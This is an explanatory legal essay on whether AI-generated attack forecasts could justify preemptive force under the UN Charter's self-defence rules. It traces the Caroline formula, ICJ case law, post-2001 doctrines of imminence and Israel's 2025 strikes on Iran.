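# Machine forecasts and the imminence requirement for preemptive force

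## What do "imminent" and "machine forecast" mean?

International law forbids states to use force against each other, but makes an exception for self-defence. The exception plainly covers a state that is already under attack. Lawyers and governments disagree about whether it also covers a state that expects an attack, and most of those who think it does require the attack to be imminent, meaning about to happen. Governments have usually had to judge imminence from incomplete intelligence. Some are now building software that estimates the chance of an attack from large amounts of data, which raises the question of what such an estimate can justify.

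Suppose a government's warning system estimates a 90 percent chance that a rival state will attack within 30 days. The rival has moved troops to the border and denies any plan to invade. The government's generals want to bomb the rival's airfields this week, while the aircraft are still there. May the government strike?

The number alone probably does little to support the case for force. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, uses the same 90 percent figure and argues that a bare likelihood would not be enough, and that the system would at least have to show the grounds for it. The rules determine what those grounds would have to cover.

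### The rules on force

The basic prohibition is Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, the organisation's 1945 founding treaty. It bars members from using or threatening force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence". "Force" here means armed force, and the type of weapon does not matter if the effects are serious enough. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on the use of force*, gives as examples a missile fired from an AI-enabled drone and a cyber operation that makes airliners crash by attacking air traffic control.

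The Charter has two exceptions to its ban on force. The first lets the UN Security Council order military action against any "threat to the peace" if it considers milder measures inadequate. The Council does not have to wait until an attack is imminent, so the imminence requirement binds only states that act without its authorization. A government with a 30-day warning could take its evidence to the Council, although any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

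The other exception is Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack ...". A state that uses the right must report to the Security Council immediately, and the right lasts only until the Council has taken the measures needed to maintain peace. Most of the disagreement is over the word "occurs". Read strictly, it rules out striking first. Those who read it more broadly rely on customary law, the unwritten rules that arise from what states do and accept as binding, and above all on a formula from the 1840s about the destruction of the steamboat *Caroline*. They argue that states have a right to use force against an imminent armed attack, which they call anticipatory self-defence.

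An armed attack is a use of force grave enough to trigger Article 51. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, held in a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States that gravity depends on scale and effects. On the Court's view, a minor border incident may break the prohibition on force without giving the victim a right to fight back. The United States has never accepted this distinction between "force" and "armed attack". If the designers of the warning system in the example trained it to count every exchange of fire across a border as an "attack", its 90 percent forecast may be of something that, on the Court's view, would not justify self-defence even after it had happened.

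Two more conditions apply to the response. The first, necessity, allows force only when no reasonable alternative would stop the attack. Roscini's alternatives include negotiation, economic sanctions, law enforcement and, against a cyber attack, defensive measures short of force. The state does not have to try these first if it could reasonably expect them to fail. The Court has called this test strict and objective, with no margin of discretion for the state, so a government cannot easily defend its use of force by saying it sincerely trusted its software.

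Proportionality limits how much force the state may use. Some lawyers compare the size of the response with the size of the attack. Roscini and most other scholars compare the response with its purpose, which is only to stop the attack. Before an attack has begun, either comparison requires a reasonable expectation of what the attack would look like, which a probability of "attack" does not provide.

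### Preemptive and preventive force

Preemptive force is used against an attack that the striking state believes is imminent. Preventive force is used against a threat that is not imminent but may mature later, such as a hostile government that might one day acquire nuclear weapons. Many scholars and some states accept preemptive force as lawful, within limits. O'Meara (2022), in *Reconceptualising the right of self-defence against 'imminent' armed attacks*, finds that scholars denounce preventive force almost universally and that states broadly reject it.

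Authors do not agree on the labels. In its 2002 National Security Strategy, the United States promised to act "preemptively" even where the time and place of the enemy's attack were uncertain, which is preventive force in the sense used here. Deeks (2015), in *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, reserves "anticipatory" for force against imminent attacks and "pre-emptive" for force against more distant ones. A British parliamentary committee has used "preventive" for action against imminent attacks, almost the reverse of O'Meara's usage. The kind of threat described in a government's statement is therefore a better guide to its meaning than the adjective used.

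Whether an attack forecast "within 30 days" is imminent depends on how one defines imminence. Roscini takes the strict view that the attack must be unavoidable and so close that there is no time to pursue alternatives. Thirty days leaves time for a good deal of diplomacy, so on this view bombing the airfields now would be preventive and unlawful. On a competing view, based on the last window of opportunity, an attack is imminent when this is the last chance to stop it, however far off it is. If the rival's aircraft will disperse to hidden bases next week, and no later defence would work, the same strike, based on the same forecast, starts to look preemptive.

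### What a machine forecast is

A machine forecast is a probability, score or alert about a future attack, computed from data by a statistical or AI system. The usual method is machine learning. Developers collect past cases with known circumstances and outcomes, and an algorithm finds patterns that connect the two, then applies them to the present. The inputs could include records of earlier conflicts, military capabilities, diplomatic communications, open-source intelligence and social media. Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, stress that the method finds correlations, not causes. It can show that attacks have tended to follow certain combinations of signs, but not why.

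Forecasting is only one of the things that military software does. Most of it today consists of decision-support systems, which inform or recommend a decision that a person formally takes. Roscini, following work by the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Geneva Academy, sorts these into three types, and the airfield case shows how they differ:

- A descriptive system organises what is already known. It might produce a map with 60 more aircraft at the border than last month.
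- A predictive system estimates what will happen. This is the one that produces the 90 percent.
- A prescriptive system recommends a course of action, for instance which runways to bomb and by what date.

Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense launched in 2017, is mainly descriptive. It identifies and categorises objects in video from drones and other surveillance systems. In Ukraine, a platform from the American company Palantir turns satellite, drone and ground reports into live maps of Russian movements and also suggests responses, so one product can belong to more than one type. A further type of system carries out the action itself. Israel's Iron Dome uses limited AI to analyse incoming threats and time its interceptions, but shooting down a rocket already in flight raises few of the problems discussed here. Deeks (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force*,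 retells a more worrying scenario, in which an Estonian soldier on the Russian border trips and fires by accident. A Russian armed robot classifies the shots as an attack, and within a second the robots on both sides are shooting at people.

Deeks, Lubell and Murray regard software that informs a decision as far less radical than software that makes one. That seems right in principle, but the distinction is less clear in practice. An official with five minutes and no way to check the 90 percent figure may contribute little beyond formal approval.

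Any warning system can fail in two ways: it can raise a false alarm, or it can miss an attack that is coming. A state that strikes because of a false alarm starts a war against a neighbour that was not going to attack it. Designers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, so somebody has to decide how bad each would be. Deeks and colleagues suggest that a government estimate the damage it would suffer if it waited, the damage it would cause if it struck unnecessarily, and the damage the enemy would do to it in return. They doubt that senior officials currently do this with anything like the care routine in health policy.

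Base rates and calibration help in judging a figure like 90 percent. The base rate is how often attacks occur in comparable periods, regardless of any warning. For most pairs of states in most months it is close to zero, and when an event is that rare, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events occur. If a system is well calibrated, attacks follow about nine in ten of its 90 percent forecasts. Checking this takes many such forecasts, and there have been few internationally recognised armed attacks since 1945. After a preemptive strike, nobody can observe whether the predicted attack would have come, so that forecast can't be checked.

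### Four questions inside one

O'Meara collects lists of the factors that scholars and governments consider relevant to whether an attack is imminent. They include the attack's timing, probability and gravity, the attacker's capability and past record, and the alternatives to force. For deciding what data can contribute, most of these factors reduce to four questions: whether the rival can attack, whether it intends to, when it would, and what besides force could stop it.

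Data give the most direct evidence of capability. Satellites and drones can observe troop movements, missile launchers and weapons stockpiles, and image recognition is good at finding and counting them. But capability is often the least disputed of the four, and many states that could attack a neighbour tomorrow have no wish to.

Intention is much harder to detect. Governments bluff, and a bluff works only if it resembles preparation for war; Deeks and colleagues give the example of Iraq's troop movements towards the Kuwaiti border during the 1990s. Intention can leave some indirect traces, and they cite a political science study that used machine learning to detect changes in authoritarian regimes' news coverage before armed conflict. But a rival that knows about the system can feed it false signals, and programmers may build their own government's preconceptions about the rival into how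 the system interprets signals. In some crises the leader has not yet decided what to do, so there is no settled intention to detect.

Deeks and colleagues think machine learning can detect cyber attacks fairly easily, because these leave recognisable patterns in network traffic. They are far more doubtful about conventional attacks, because states go to war in such varied circumstances that past cases may be a poor guide. The forecast's time window also matters, because "within 30 days" covers both an attack tomorrow morning and an attack in four weeks, and on the strict view of imminence only the first could justify a strike today.

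A forecast helps least with the remaining question, which is what else could stop the attack. The government needs to know what would happen if it issued a public warning, moved its own aircraft out of range or asked an ally to mediate. These are questions about cause and effect, but a system trained on correlations estimates only what tends to happen in conditions like the present ones. More elaborate software might help. Roscini suggests that AI-assisted wargames could simulate alternatives and their consequences, but also doubts that programmers can turn an idea like "reasonably available" into code. Even a perfect forecast would leave the question open, because an attack that is certain if nobody acts may still be avoidable by peaceful means. Early warning helps a state defend itself, but it also weakens the legal case for striking first because it gives the government time to try more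 of those means.

Roscini reports, however, that some commentators want to loosen the imminence requirement if AI turns out to predict attacks better than people do. In Roscini's example of where this could lead, a system predicts from a leader's psychological profile, past conduct and arsenal that the leader will eventually attack a neighbour, and the neighbour claims a right to remove the leader now. Roscini objects that this treats a probability as a certainty.

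Forecasts might instead tighten the limit. States must judge necessity on all the information reasonably available to them, and Roscini suggests that better tools could raise that standard, which would make it harder to excuse a strike based on a hunch. Or forecasts might leave the law unchanged. Article 51 does not prescribe how a government should find out about an attack, and a government could weigh a machine forecast like any other intelligence, such as an intercepted phone call or a spy's report.

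Machine forecasts could change how governments behave even if the law stayed the same. A government that trusts its forecasts may be tempted to strike earlier, and a rival that knows this has a reason to move earlier still. Even a quite accurate system can reduce what strategists call crisis stability, the degree to which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first.

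## What does the Caroline test require, and is it binding today?

Governments and lawyers who defend a right to strike first usually start from a formula that Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote in an 1841 letter during a dispute over the burning of the steamboat Caroline. Lawyers quote the formula constantly, but its legal standing is less secure than that suggests.

### The raid and the letters

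In December 1837, rebels against British rule in Upper Canada, now southern Ontario, held Navy Island, on the Canadian side of the Niagara River. An American steamboat, the *Caroline*, supplied them from the New York shore. On the night of 29 December, a party under Commander Andrew Drew of the Royal Navy crossed the river, seized the boat at its mooring, set it on fire and set it adrift. Watt (1931), in *The case of Alexander McLeod*, found that later writers had embellished the story considerably. The boat sank a mile or two above Niagara Falls and did not go over them. "Fort Schlosser", whose guns supposedly covered the boat, was a tavern. The evidence proved one death, that of Amos Durfee, an American.

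The United States demanded redress in May 1838. Lord Palmerston, the British foreign secretary, took more than three years to answer, apparently hoping the Americans would forget. But in November 1840 New York arrested Alexander McLeod, a Canadian deputy sheriff, and charged him with murder and arson for the raid. Watt places McLeod five or six miles away on the night of the raid. Palmerston told Henry Fox, the British minister in Washington, to leave the city if New York executed McLeod. Fox demanded McLeod's release, arguing that the raid was a public act of the British government and that no American court could try an individual for it.

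In his reply of 24 April 1841, Webster accepted this argument but said that Britain had to justify the raid if it took responsibility for it. In a passage that Roscini quotes, he wrote that the extent of self-defence is "a question to be judged of by the circumstances of each particular case". But for a hostile act on the territory of a country at peace, Britain had to show a clear and absolute necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It also had to show that the raiders did nothing "unreasonable or excessive". For the night of the raid, Webster wanted Britain to show that warning the people on board was impracticable or useless, that the raiders could not wait for daylight, and that seizing and holding the boat would not have been enough.

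Lord Ashburton, whom Britain sent to settle this and other disputes, accepted the standard in July 1842 and argued that the raid met it. He also regretted "that some explanation and apology for this occurrence had not immediately been made". Webster repeated the formula in a letter of 6 August and did not pursue the matter further. The two governments had agreed on the test but not on whether the raid met it.

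The raid is also an odd precedent for striking first, because the rebellion was already under way. O'Meara, relying on Craig Forcese's history of the affair, thinks the raid may be better understood as a response to an attack in progress. The formula's authority for anticipatory self-defence therefore comes mostly from how later lawyers used Webster's words.

### The formula, part by part

Applied to the government with a 90 percent forecast of an attack within 30 days, the parts of the formula work as follows:

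- *Instant* and *no moment for deliberation* concern time. A government with 30 days' warning has plenty of moments for deliberation, unless something closes off its options sooner.
- *Overwhelming* concerns the pressure on the state, and so mainly the gravity of what it faces. A bare forecast of "attack" does not establish this.
- *No choice of means* concerns alternatives. The government would have to explain why moving its own aircraft, warning the rival publicly or going to the Security Council would fail.
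- *Nothing unreasonable or excessive* limits the strike itself, and is the ancestor of the modern proportionality rule.

None of these phrases deals directly with certainty. Hugo Grotius, the Dutch jurist whose 1625 treatise is a founding text of international law, explicitly required it, allowing war in defence of life only when the danger is "immediate and certain, not when it is merely assumed". *The Problem of Imminence in an Uncertain World* (Lubell, 2014) quotes another passage in which Grotius calls it repugnant to attack a neighbour on "the bare probability of some remote, or future annoyance". Webster's nearest equivalent was to place the burden of proof on the state that had used force.

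Taken literally, Grotius's "certain" would rule out every strike before an attack, with or without machine forecasts. Lubell points out that troops marching to a border can turn back, crews may load missiles and never fire them, and commanders can rescind an order at the last moment. The requirement can therefore only mean that an attack must be certain enough, and how certain depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do. Lubell gives the example of a government that would want 95 percent certainty before acting against a conventional attack but might act at 80 percent if it feared a weapon of mass destruction, though no court has adopted such figures.

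Two restrictions in Lubell's argument limit how a machine forecast could be used in the legal test. First, the trade-off applies only when there is a specific, identifiable attack to stop, and hostility between two countries does not count as one, however strong. Second, predictions get less reliable as they reach further ahead. Far more can change before an attack expected in three years than before one expected in hours or days, and there are more ways to prevent it without force. Lubell also notes that governments are biased in how they weigh the two errors, because the people who die because of a false alarm are mostly on the other side of the border.

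As O'Meara points out, Webster used "instant" and "overwhelming" to describe the *necessity* of self-defence, and he never used the word "imminent". In 2017 the British Attorney General wrongly said that the *Caroline* case applied those words to a threatened *attack*. The difference matters because a distant attack can create an immediate need to act if the means of stopping it are about to disappear.

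### From Nuremberg to the High-level Panel

The formula's first major test came at the Nuremberg trial of the major German war criminals. The defence argued that Germany had invaded Norway in 1940 to get there before the Allies. The tribunal applied Webster's words and rejected the argument. It found that Germany had at most been trying to "prevent an Allied occupation at some future date", not to forestall an imminent landing. The judges thus distinguished preventive from preemptive force, using evidence of what the German planners believed. The judgment has limits as a precedent because the tribunal was judging individuals for acts committed before the UN Charter existed.

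By then the Charter had changed the text that everyone had to argue from. At the San Francisco conference in 1945, a member of the American delegation asked what the draft article on self-defence would mean if a hostile fleet had set out for the Americas but had not yet attacked. Harold Stassen, who was handling the text, replied that the United States could not attack that fleet, though it could send its own and be ready. The exchange shows how one important delegation understood the article, but it does not bind other states, and lawyers soon disagreed. Lubell quotes Josef Kunz, who wrote in 1947 that an "imminent" attack does not suffice under Article 51, and Derek Bowett, who argued in 1958 that the article left the older right intact.

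State practice since then has not settled the dispute. On 5 June 1967, after Egypt had massed troops in Sinai, expelled UN peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping, Israel destroyed much of the Egyptian air force on the ground. The legal scholar Thomas Franck argued that most of the world saw this as self-defence against an imminent attack, and tolerated it. Other scholars read the episode differently, with some reason, since Israel at first told the Security Council that Egypt had moved against it. Such claims are fairly typical, as O'Meara finds that states rarely justify force by anticipation alone and prefer to point to an attack that has already happened. This makes state practice hard to interpret, because a government that stretches the facts to claim an earlier attack shows little confidence in a right to strike first.

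Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, is a clearer case. Israel told the Security Council that Iraq meant to build atomic bombs there for use against Israel. It said it had to strike before the reactor went "hot", since waiting would have made an attack too dangerous. Every state that spoke in the debates denounced the strike. The Council unanimously called it a clear violation of the Charter in Resolution 487, and the General Assembly called it aggression.

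States gave different reasons for the unanimous condemnation. Mexico, Spain and Syria were among those that objected that there had been no actual armed attack on Israel, a position that would rule out any right to strike first. Britain complained that there was no "instant or overwhelming necessity", which is Webster's test. The United States said its view rested solely on Israel's failure to exhaust peaceful means. When the Israeli representative cited the British jurist Humphrey Waldock in support of anticipatory action, the Iraqi representative pointed out that the quotation omitted Waldock's condition that the attack be imminent. Osirak is therefore strong evidence against preventive force, but weak evidence about force against an imminent attack. Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected reactor in Syria drew far less attention, but it adds little evidence because Syria wanted to avoid scrutiny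 of the site and Israel did not acknowledge the strike until 2018.

In 2004 a High-level Panel appointed by UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan stated that under "long established international law" a threatened state may use force if the attack is imminent, no other means would deflect it and the force is proportionate. The panel's example of a non-imminent threat was a state acquiring, with allegedly hostile intent, the capability to make nuclear weapons. Annan agreed the following year that Article 51 fully covers imminent threats.

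The Non-Aligned Movement, which represents more than half of the world's states, answered that Article 51 is restrictive and that nobody should rewrite or reinterpret it. In 2014 the movement again rejected "pre-emptive" self-defence. O'Meara takes this as a rejection of preventive force, although a government opposed to all force before an attack could also have endorsed that statement.

### What the Court has decided

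The International Court of Justice (ICJ) has twice avoided deciding whether a state may use force in response to an imminent attack. In the 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the United States argued that Nicaragua had already attacked its neighbours. The ICJ ruled that the United States had acted unlawfully by training, arming and financing the contra rebels and by attacking Nicaraguan territory. Because neither side had raised the lawfulness of responding to an imminent attack, the Court said that it "expresses no view on that issue".

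The second occasion was the ICJ's *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005). The Democratic Republic of the Congo accused Uganda of aggression. Uganda replied that the Congo had consented to the presence of its troops until September 1998 and again from July 1999, and that it had acted in self-defence in the ten months between. Uganda too claimed to be responding to attacks that had already happened, so the Court again declined to address imminent ones. The Court rejected Uganda's defence, and its main holding was that Uganda's operations between August 1998 and June 2003 violated the prohibition on aggressive force (McGuinness 2006).

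Two remarks in the judgment bear on striking first. The Court observed that the security needs in a document from Uganda's high command were "essentially preventative". It also held that Article 51 does not allow a state to use force to protect "perceived security interests" outside the article's limits. O'Meara reads this as an implicit rejection of preventive force, which seems right. It may also suggest that the judges would be sceptical about using force against imminent attacks, but this is a guess, since nobody has brought such a case.

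A third judgment, about dams on the Danube, is more relevant to long-range forecasts. Hungary had abandoned a joint project with Czechoslovakia and pleaded ecological necessity. The Court said in 1997 that a peril can count as imminent, "however far off it might be", if a state establishes that it is nonetheless certain and inevitable. Lubell warns against applying this to self-defence. The Danube case concerned an environmental danger, which can be assessed scientifically, whereas forecasting an attack requires guessing another government's political and military intentions. Even if the passage did apply to self-defence, the state would have to show that the attack was certain and inevitable, which a 90 percent forecast does not do.

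The *Caroline* formula comes from a letter between two governments, so it binds other states only if it reflects customary law. The international lawyer Tom Ruys concluded in 2010 that a right to strike first lacked the widespread acceptance that customary law requires. Express support had grown, but a large group of states consistently opposed it. O'Meara, writing in 2022, still finds the practice inconclusive, though Estonia, India, Japan, the Netherlands and Turkey are among the states that have recently recognised a right to act against imminent attacks. Iran also recognised one while protesting against an Israeli strike.

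Necessity is much more clearly binding than imminence, because the International Court of Justice has repeatedly affirmed it as customary law. Webster's demand that there be no other means therefore still binds, in modern form, every state that claims self-defence. His words about time, "instant" and "no moment for deliberation", limit only a right to strike first, and states still dispute whether that right exists.

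### Three readings of the law

The most restrictive reading allows no self-defence until an attack occurs. Ian Brownlie, a British international lawyer, defended it in 1963, and the Belgian scholar Olivier Corten is among its leading defenders today. The Charter's text supports this reading, since Article 51 makes the right depend on an attack that "occurs". Brownlie also thought it anachronistic to read the Charter through the *Caroline*. In the 1840s international law did not prohibit war, and statesmen hardly distinguished self-defence from self-preservation, so Webster was not describing an exception to anything like Article 2(4). A practical argument for the restrictive reading is that a powerful state can nearly always find some future attack to fear, so a rule that requires an actual attack is harder to abuse than one that relies on a prediction.

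Rosalyn Higgins, a former president of the Court, stated the usual objection that Article 51 cannot require a state "to passively accept its fate before it can defend itself". Lawyers who favour the restrictive reading can soften this by dating the start of the attack earlier. Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli scholar, argues that an attack begins once the attacker has embarked on an "apparently irreversible course of action", so the victim may intercept it before the first blow lands. Lubell doubts that this helps much. If missiles are in flight and nobody can recall them, the attack has already begun and ordinary self-defence applies. If troops are still moving towards the border, their government can call them back, so a strike on them is still anticipatory. In the airfield example, the rival's aircraft are still on the ground, so on the restrictive reading even a 99.9 percent forecast would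 not make bombing them lawful.

The second reading permits force against a strictly imminent attack. According to O'Meara, most scholars now accept some such right, usually along the lines of the *Caroline*. Its supporters stress that Article 51 preserves an "inherent" right, which must have had some content before 1945. Judge Stephen Schwebel, dissenting in the Nicaragua case, objected to reading the article as allowing self-defence "if, and only if" an armed attack occurs. The difference between the reactions to the 1967 war and to Osirak also fits this reading fairly well, if Franck is right about 1967.

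Lubell, who states the strict version most carefully, defines an imminent attack as a specific, identifiable one that is reasonably certain to come in the foreseeable future. Imminence is then a third requirement alongside necessity and proportionality. An attack can be imminent without force being necessary, for example if the Security Council is already acting to stop it. A state might also argue that it needs to act now against an attack that is not imminent, but Lubell thinks that argument would probably fail.

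The European Union's fact-finding mission on the 2008 war in Georgia took a similar view, requiring a concrete danger that others could verify objectively. It found that Russian troops near the border may have indicated an abstract danger, but that there was "not enough evidence to ascertain such an imminent attack". A warning system that relied mainly on troop movements would face the same difficulty.

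Under a strict test, a state may lose its only chance of an effective defence while it waits. A third group of lawyers therefore treats imminence as a judgment about the whole situation, which O'Meara, following Christian Henderson, calls "contextual imminence". The Chatham House Principles, which a group of British-based international lawyers published in 2006, list the gravity of the attack, the attacker's capability, the geography of the defending state and the record of past attacks alongside timing. Dapo Akande and Thomas Liefländer add likelihood. Marko Milanovic goes further and regards imminence as a matter of likelihood rather than time. The best argument for this view is the case of a severe and highly probable attack that is still some way off but that the victim can stop only now. If the purpose of self-defence is to let states defend themselves, a fixed limit in days seems arbitrary.

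Lubell objects that nobody has said clearly how the factors combine. If the gravity of a threat can make up for its distance in time, a sufficiently terrible weapon could make an attack at almost any date count as imminent. It is also unclear whether the state must be about to lose its chance to stop a particular attack, to prevent the acquisition of a weapon, or merely to destroy that weapon. Gravity could also limit anticipatory self-defence. Its defenders usually illustrate it with devastating attacks, so perhaps it should be available only against those. Lubell would rather governments openly dropped the imminence requirement than kept the word when it no longer meant anything.

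O'Meara accepts part of this but draws a less alarming conclusion. Once imminence includes the alternatives to force and the time left to use them, it is no longer a separate requirement from necessity, because both depend on whether force now is the only reasonable way to stop the attack. The state must still have positively identified a future attack, and it may not use force against a merely latent threat, however grave. Israel's strike on the Osirak reactor would still be unlawful on this reading, since the reactor was not yet operating and Israel had peaceful alternatives, including the Security Council. O'Meara doubts that this contextual version of imminence is already the law.

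This is a persuasive reading of Webster, because the adjectives do describe the necessity. But two of his phrases still put a time limit on that necessity, and treating imminence as part of necessity removes a check that outsiders can apply. A foreign government can often tell whether troops were about to cross a border, but will find it much harder to judge whether a month of diplomacy would have failed.

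On O'Meara's account, the 30 days would not settle the airfield case, because the government could still try to show that this week is its last chance to stop the attack. The 90 percent figure would support only the claim that an attack is likely. The government would need other evidence that the aircraft are about to disperse, that it could not defend itself after they dispersed, and that no measure short of bombing them would stop the attack.

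## How have governments loosened the imminence requirement since 2001?

After 11 September 2001, American and British government lawyers began to argue that a state could treat an attack as imminent without knowing when or where it would come. They developed this argument over about fifteen years, mostly with terrorist groups in mind. In 2025 and 2026, defenders of the Israeli and American attacks on Iran applied similar reasoning to a threat from a state, but persuaded far fewer people.

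### The main texts, from 2002 to 2017

The White House published the first and broadest case for loosening the requirement in September 2002, in a chapter of its National Security Strategy called *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*. It acknowledged that lawyers had often allowed preemption only against an imminent threat, which usually meant armies, navies and air forces visibly preparing to attack. It argued that "rogue states" and terrorists would give no such warning, because their weapons would be easy to hide and to deliver covertly. It concluded that the United States had to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to these enemies' capabilities and aims.

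This changed what counts as evidence. Other governments can see a mobilisation start and stop, but a hostile state may have dangerous weapons and aggressive aims for decades without attacking. The administration also let high stakes make up for missing evidence. It wrote that "the greater the threat, the greater is the risk of inaction", and so the stronger the case for acting even when the time and place of the attack were unknown. O'Hanlon and Rice (2002) pointed out in *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption* that this widened "preemption" to include preventive war. The White House warned other nations not to use preemption "as a pretext for aggression", but it did not say how likely an attack had to be to justify preemption.

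Within five weeks, the Justice Department answered in a legal opinion on war with Iraq. *The Egan speech and the Bush Doctrine*, an essay in the American online security-law forum Just Security, quotes the key passage, under which the president could lawfully use force even if the probability that Iraq would attack with weapons of mass destruction, or hand them to terrorists, were "relatively low". He also did not need information that a chance to stop the attack was about to disappear. Under that standard, a machine forecast of a 5 percent chance of attack might have been enough if the weapon was destructive enough. The United States did not rely on this theory when it invaded Iraq in 2003, so the opinion is much better evidence of how far government lawyers were willing to go than of what states accept as law.

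The next text was more careful. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published a set of principles on self-defence against non-state actors, meaning groups such as al-Qaeda. They followed detailed discussions among government and military lawyers from several states. Principle 8 makes imminence depend on all the relevant circumstances, including:

- the nature of the threat and how immediate it is;
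- how probable an attack is;
- whether the attack would continue an existing pattern of armed activity;
- how much harm it would probably do if nobody acted to reduce it;
- whether the state is likely to get another chance to defend itself with less harm to bystanders.

Immediacy is still on the list, but as one of several factors. Bethlehem added that a state does not need specific evidence of where an attack will happen or what form it will take, provided that it has a "reasonable and objective basis" for concluding that one is imminent. Because the basis must be objective, a sincere belief is not enough. But the proviso is somewhat circular, since the basis has to support a conclusion that an attack is imminent, and the factors that define "imminent" have no set weights. A very large attack with a modest probability might count as imminent or not, depending on who weighs the factors.

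The American government adopted these factors in April 2016, when Brian Egan, the State Department's legal adviser, explained the campaign against the Islamic State group in a speech that Lawfare published as *State Department Legal Adviser Brian Egan's Speech at ASIL*. He said that the United States considers them before it first uses force against a particular non-state group. He added that once a state has lawfully used force against a group because of an actual or imminent attack, it need not reassess imminence before each later strike, as long as hostilities have not ended. This rule is sensible enough during a continuous campaign, but the State Department applied it to Iran ten years later.

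Jack Goldsmith, an American legal scholar, thought that Egan's position was virtually the same as the Bush administration's. Bethlehem disagreed, and the Just Security essay supports him on one important point. Al-Qaeda had already attacked the United States, which was strong evidence that it would try again, whereas the Bush administration had claimed a right to strike groups and states that had never attacked and perhaps could not. This difference is real in practice but less firmly grounded in the text, because nothing in Bethlehem's list requires an earlier attack.

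Jeremy Wright, the British attorney general, endorsed Principle 8 in January 2017, again for attacks by non-state actors. In the *Attorney General's speech at the International Institute for Strategic Studies*, he turned the factors into questions that British officials ask before using force, including how certain the attack is, how soon it could come, whether this could be the last clear opportunity to act, and whether anything else could credibly prevent it. He also set a limit missing from the 2002 strategy, saying that Britain did not accept that a state may use force "to prevent a threat from materialising in the first place".

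*The United Kingdom's "Modern Law of Self-Defence"*, published in Just Security, argued that Wright left the British position less clear than before because he failed to distinguish two different interpretations of imminence. This criticism seems fair, because asking how soon an attack could come and asking whether this is the last chance to stop it can produce opposite answers, and Wright did not say which should prevail. Australia's attorney-general addressed the subject that April in *The Right of Self-Defence*, citing Wright's speech.

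### The last window of opportunity

Some lawyers would give priority to whether the state has reached its last chance to defend itself effectively. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, proposed this test in 2003 and restated it in *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025), in Articles of War, published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy. He thinks it would be absurd to make a state "take the first hit" when it could defend itself effectively by acting earlier. Under his test, a state may strike first if the adversary is capable of attacking and irrevocably committed to doing so, and if the state will be unable to defend itself effectively unless it acts now. A strike that fails any of these three conditions is preventive and unlawful under the test.

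The original test is strict about everything except time. The attack must be "almost certainly going to occur", a much higher standard than the Justice Department set in 2002. In the airfield example, the rival's aircraft give it the capability, and their coming dispersal might show that the window for acting is closing. But a 90 percent forecast leaves a one in ten chance that no attack is coming, and even a high probability does not prove that the rival's leader has irrevocably decided to attack. The forecast could be the same for a leader who is still undecided but has attacked in nine of ten similar situations.

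Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, rejects the test in *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (2025), a post on the blog Opinio Juris. His first objection is that states have not accepted it. Only Britain, the United States and Australia had openly claimed a right to use force under it, and Israel probably joined them in June 2025. Heller contrasts these four with the 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement, which in 2019 repeated its opposition to any reinterpretation of Article 51. Customary law can grow from the practice of a few states if the others acquiesce, but the Movement's members have objected repeatedly.

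Heller's count appears to overstate how many members of the movement hold the most restrictive view he finds in the joint statements. India and Iran are both members, and both have recognised a right to act against imminent attacks. Still, a government can accept force against an attack that is about to happen without accepting it against an attack with no expected date. Heller's conclusion about the law therefore looks right even if his total is much too high.

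The other objection is that the test has no clear limits, which Heller supports with Schmitt's own writing. In February 2022 Schmitt rejected Russia's claim to be defending itself against Ukraine, and listed the capability to mount an attack among the essential elements. In June 2025, when nobody claimed that Iran had a nuclear weapon, Schmitt thought it "not unreasonable" to extend capability to the likelihood of acquiring one in the near term, particularly if the weapon could then be hidden underground. Heller asks whether "near-term" means a week, a month or a year, and whether "likelihood" means more probable than not or something stronger. He also asks whether a state without powerful bunker-busting bombs may strike earlier than one that has them, because its last opportunity to act would come sooner.

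Schmitt argues that an existential threat gives a state more leeway, so he could reply that nuclear weapons are a special case. But the change makes the prediction much harder, because the state must now forecast that its adversary will get a weapon and then decide to use it, and that no later chance to intervene will arise. Heller expects this to lead to honest mistakes and, more often, dishonest excuses. However, he also thinks the most restrictive reading of Article 51 may be too restrictive in an age of hypersonic missiles.

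### Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear and missile sites and killed military commanders and nuclear scientists. About a week later the United States bombed nuclear facilities at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. In a letter to the Security Council on 17 June, Israel said that it had acted as a last resort to thwart "the threat of imminent Iranian attacks". It also called the operation "the last window of opportunity to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons". *Legal debate on the conflict between Israel and Iran* (Orakhelashvili, 2025) calls the letter rather sparse on legal detail.

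The purpose of self-defence is to stop an attack, and stopping a state from acquiring a weapon comes at least one step earlier. Israel's public case linked the two by combining Iran's nuclear progress with its leaders' stated wish to see Israel destroyed. *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War*, by Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany for the Israel Democracy Institute, cites media reports that Israeli intelligence also believed Iran was making final preparations to test the assembly of a weapon, under cover of its talks with the United States.

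The public evidence on Iran's capability was mixed. In March 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said that the intelligence agencies still assessed that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, but that its stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without one. In April the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, said that Iran was months, not years, away from a weapon. On 12 June the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. This evidence supports a forecast that Iran could soon have built a bomb, but gives little indication of whether it would have used one.

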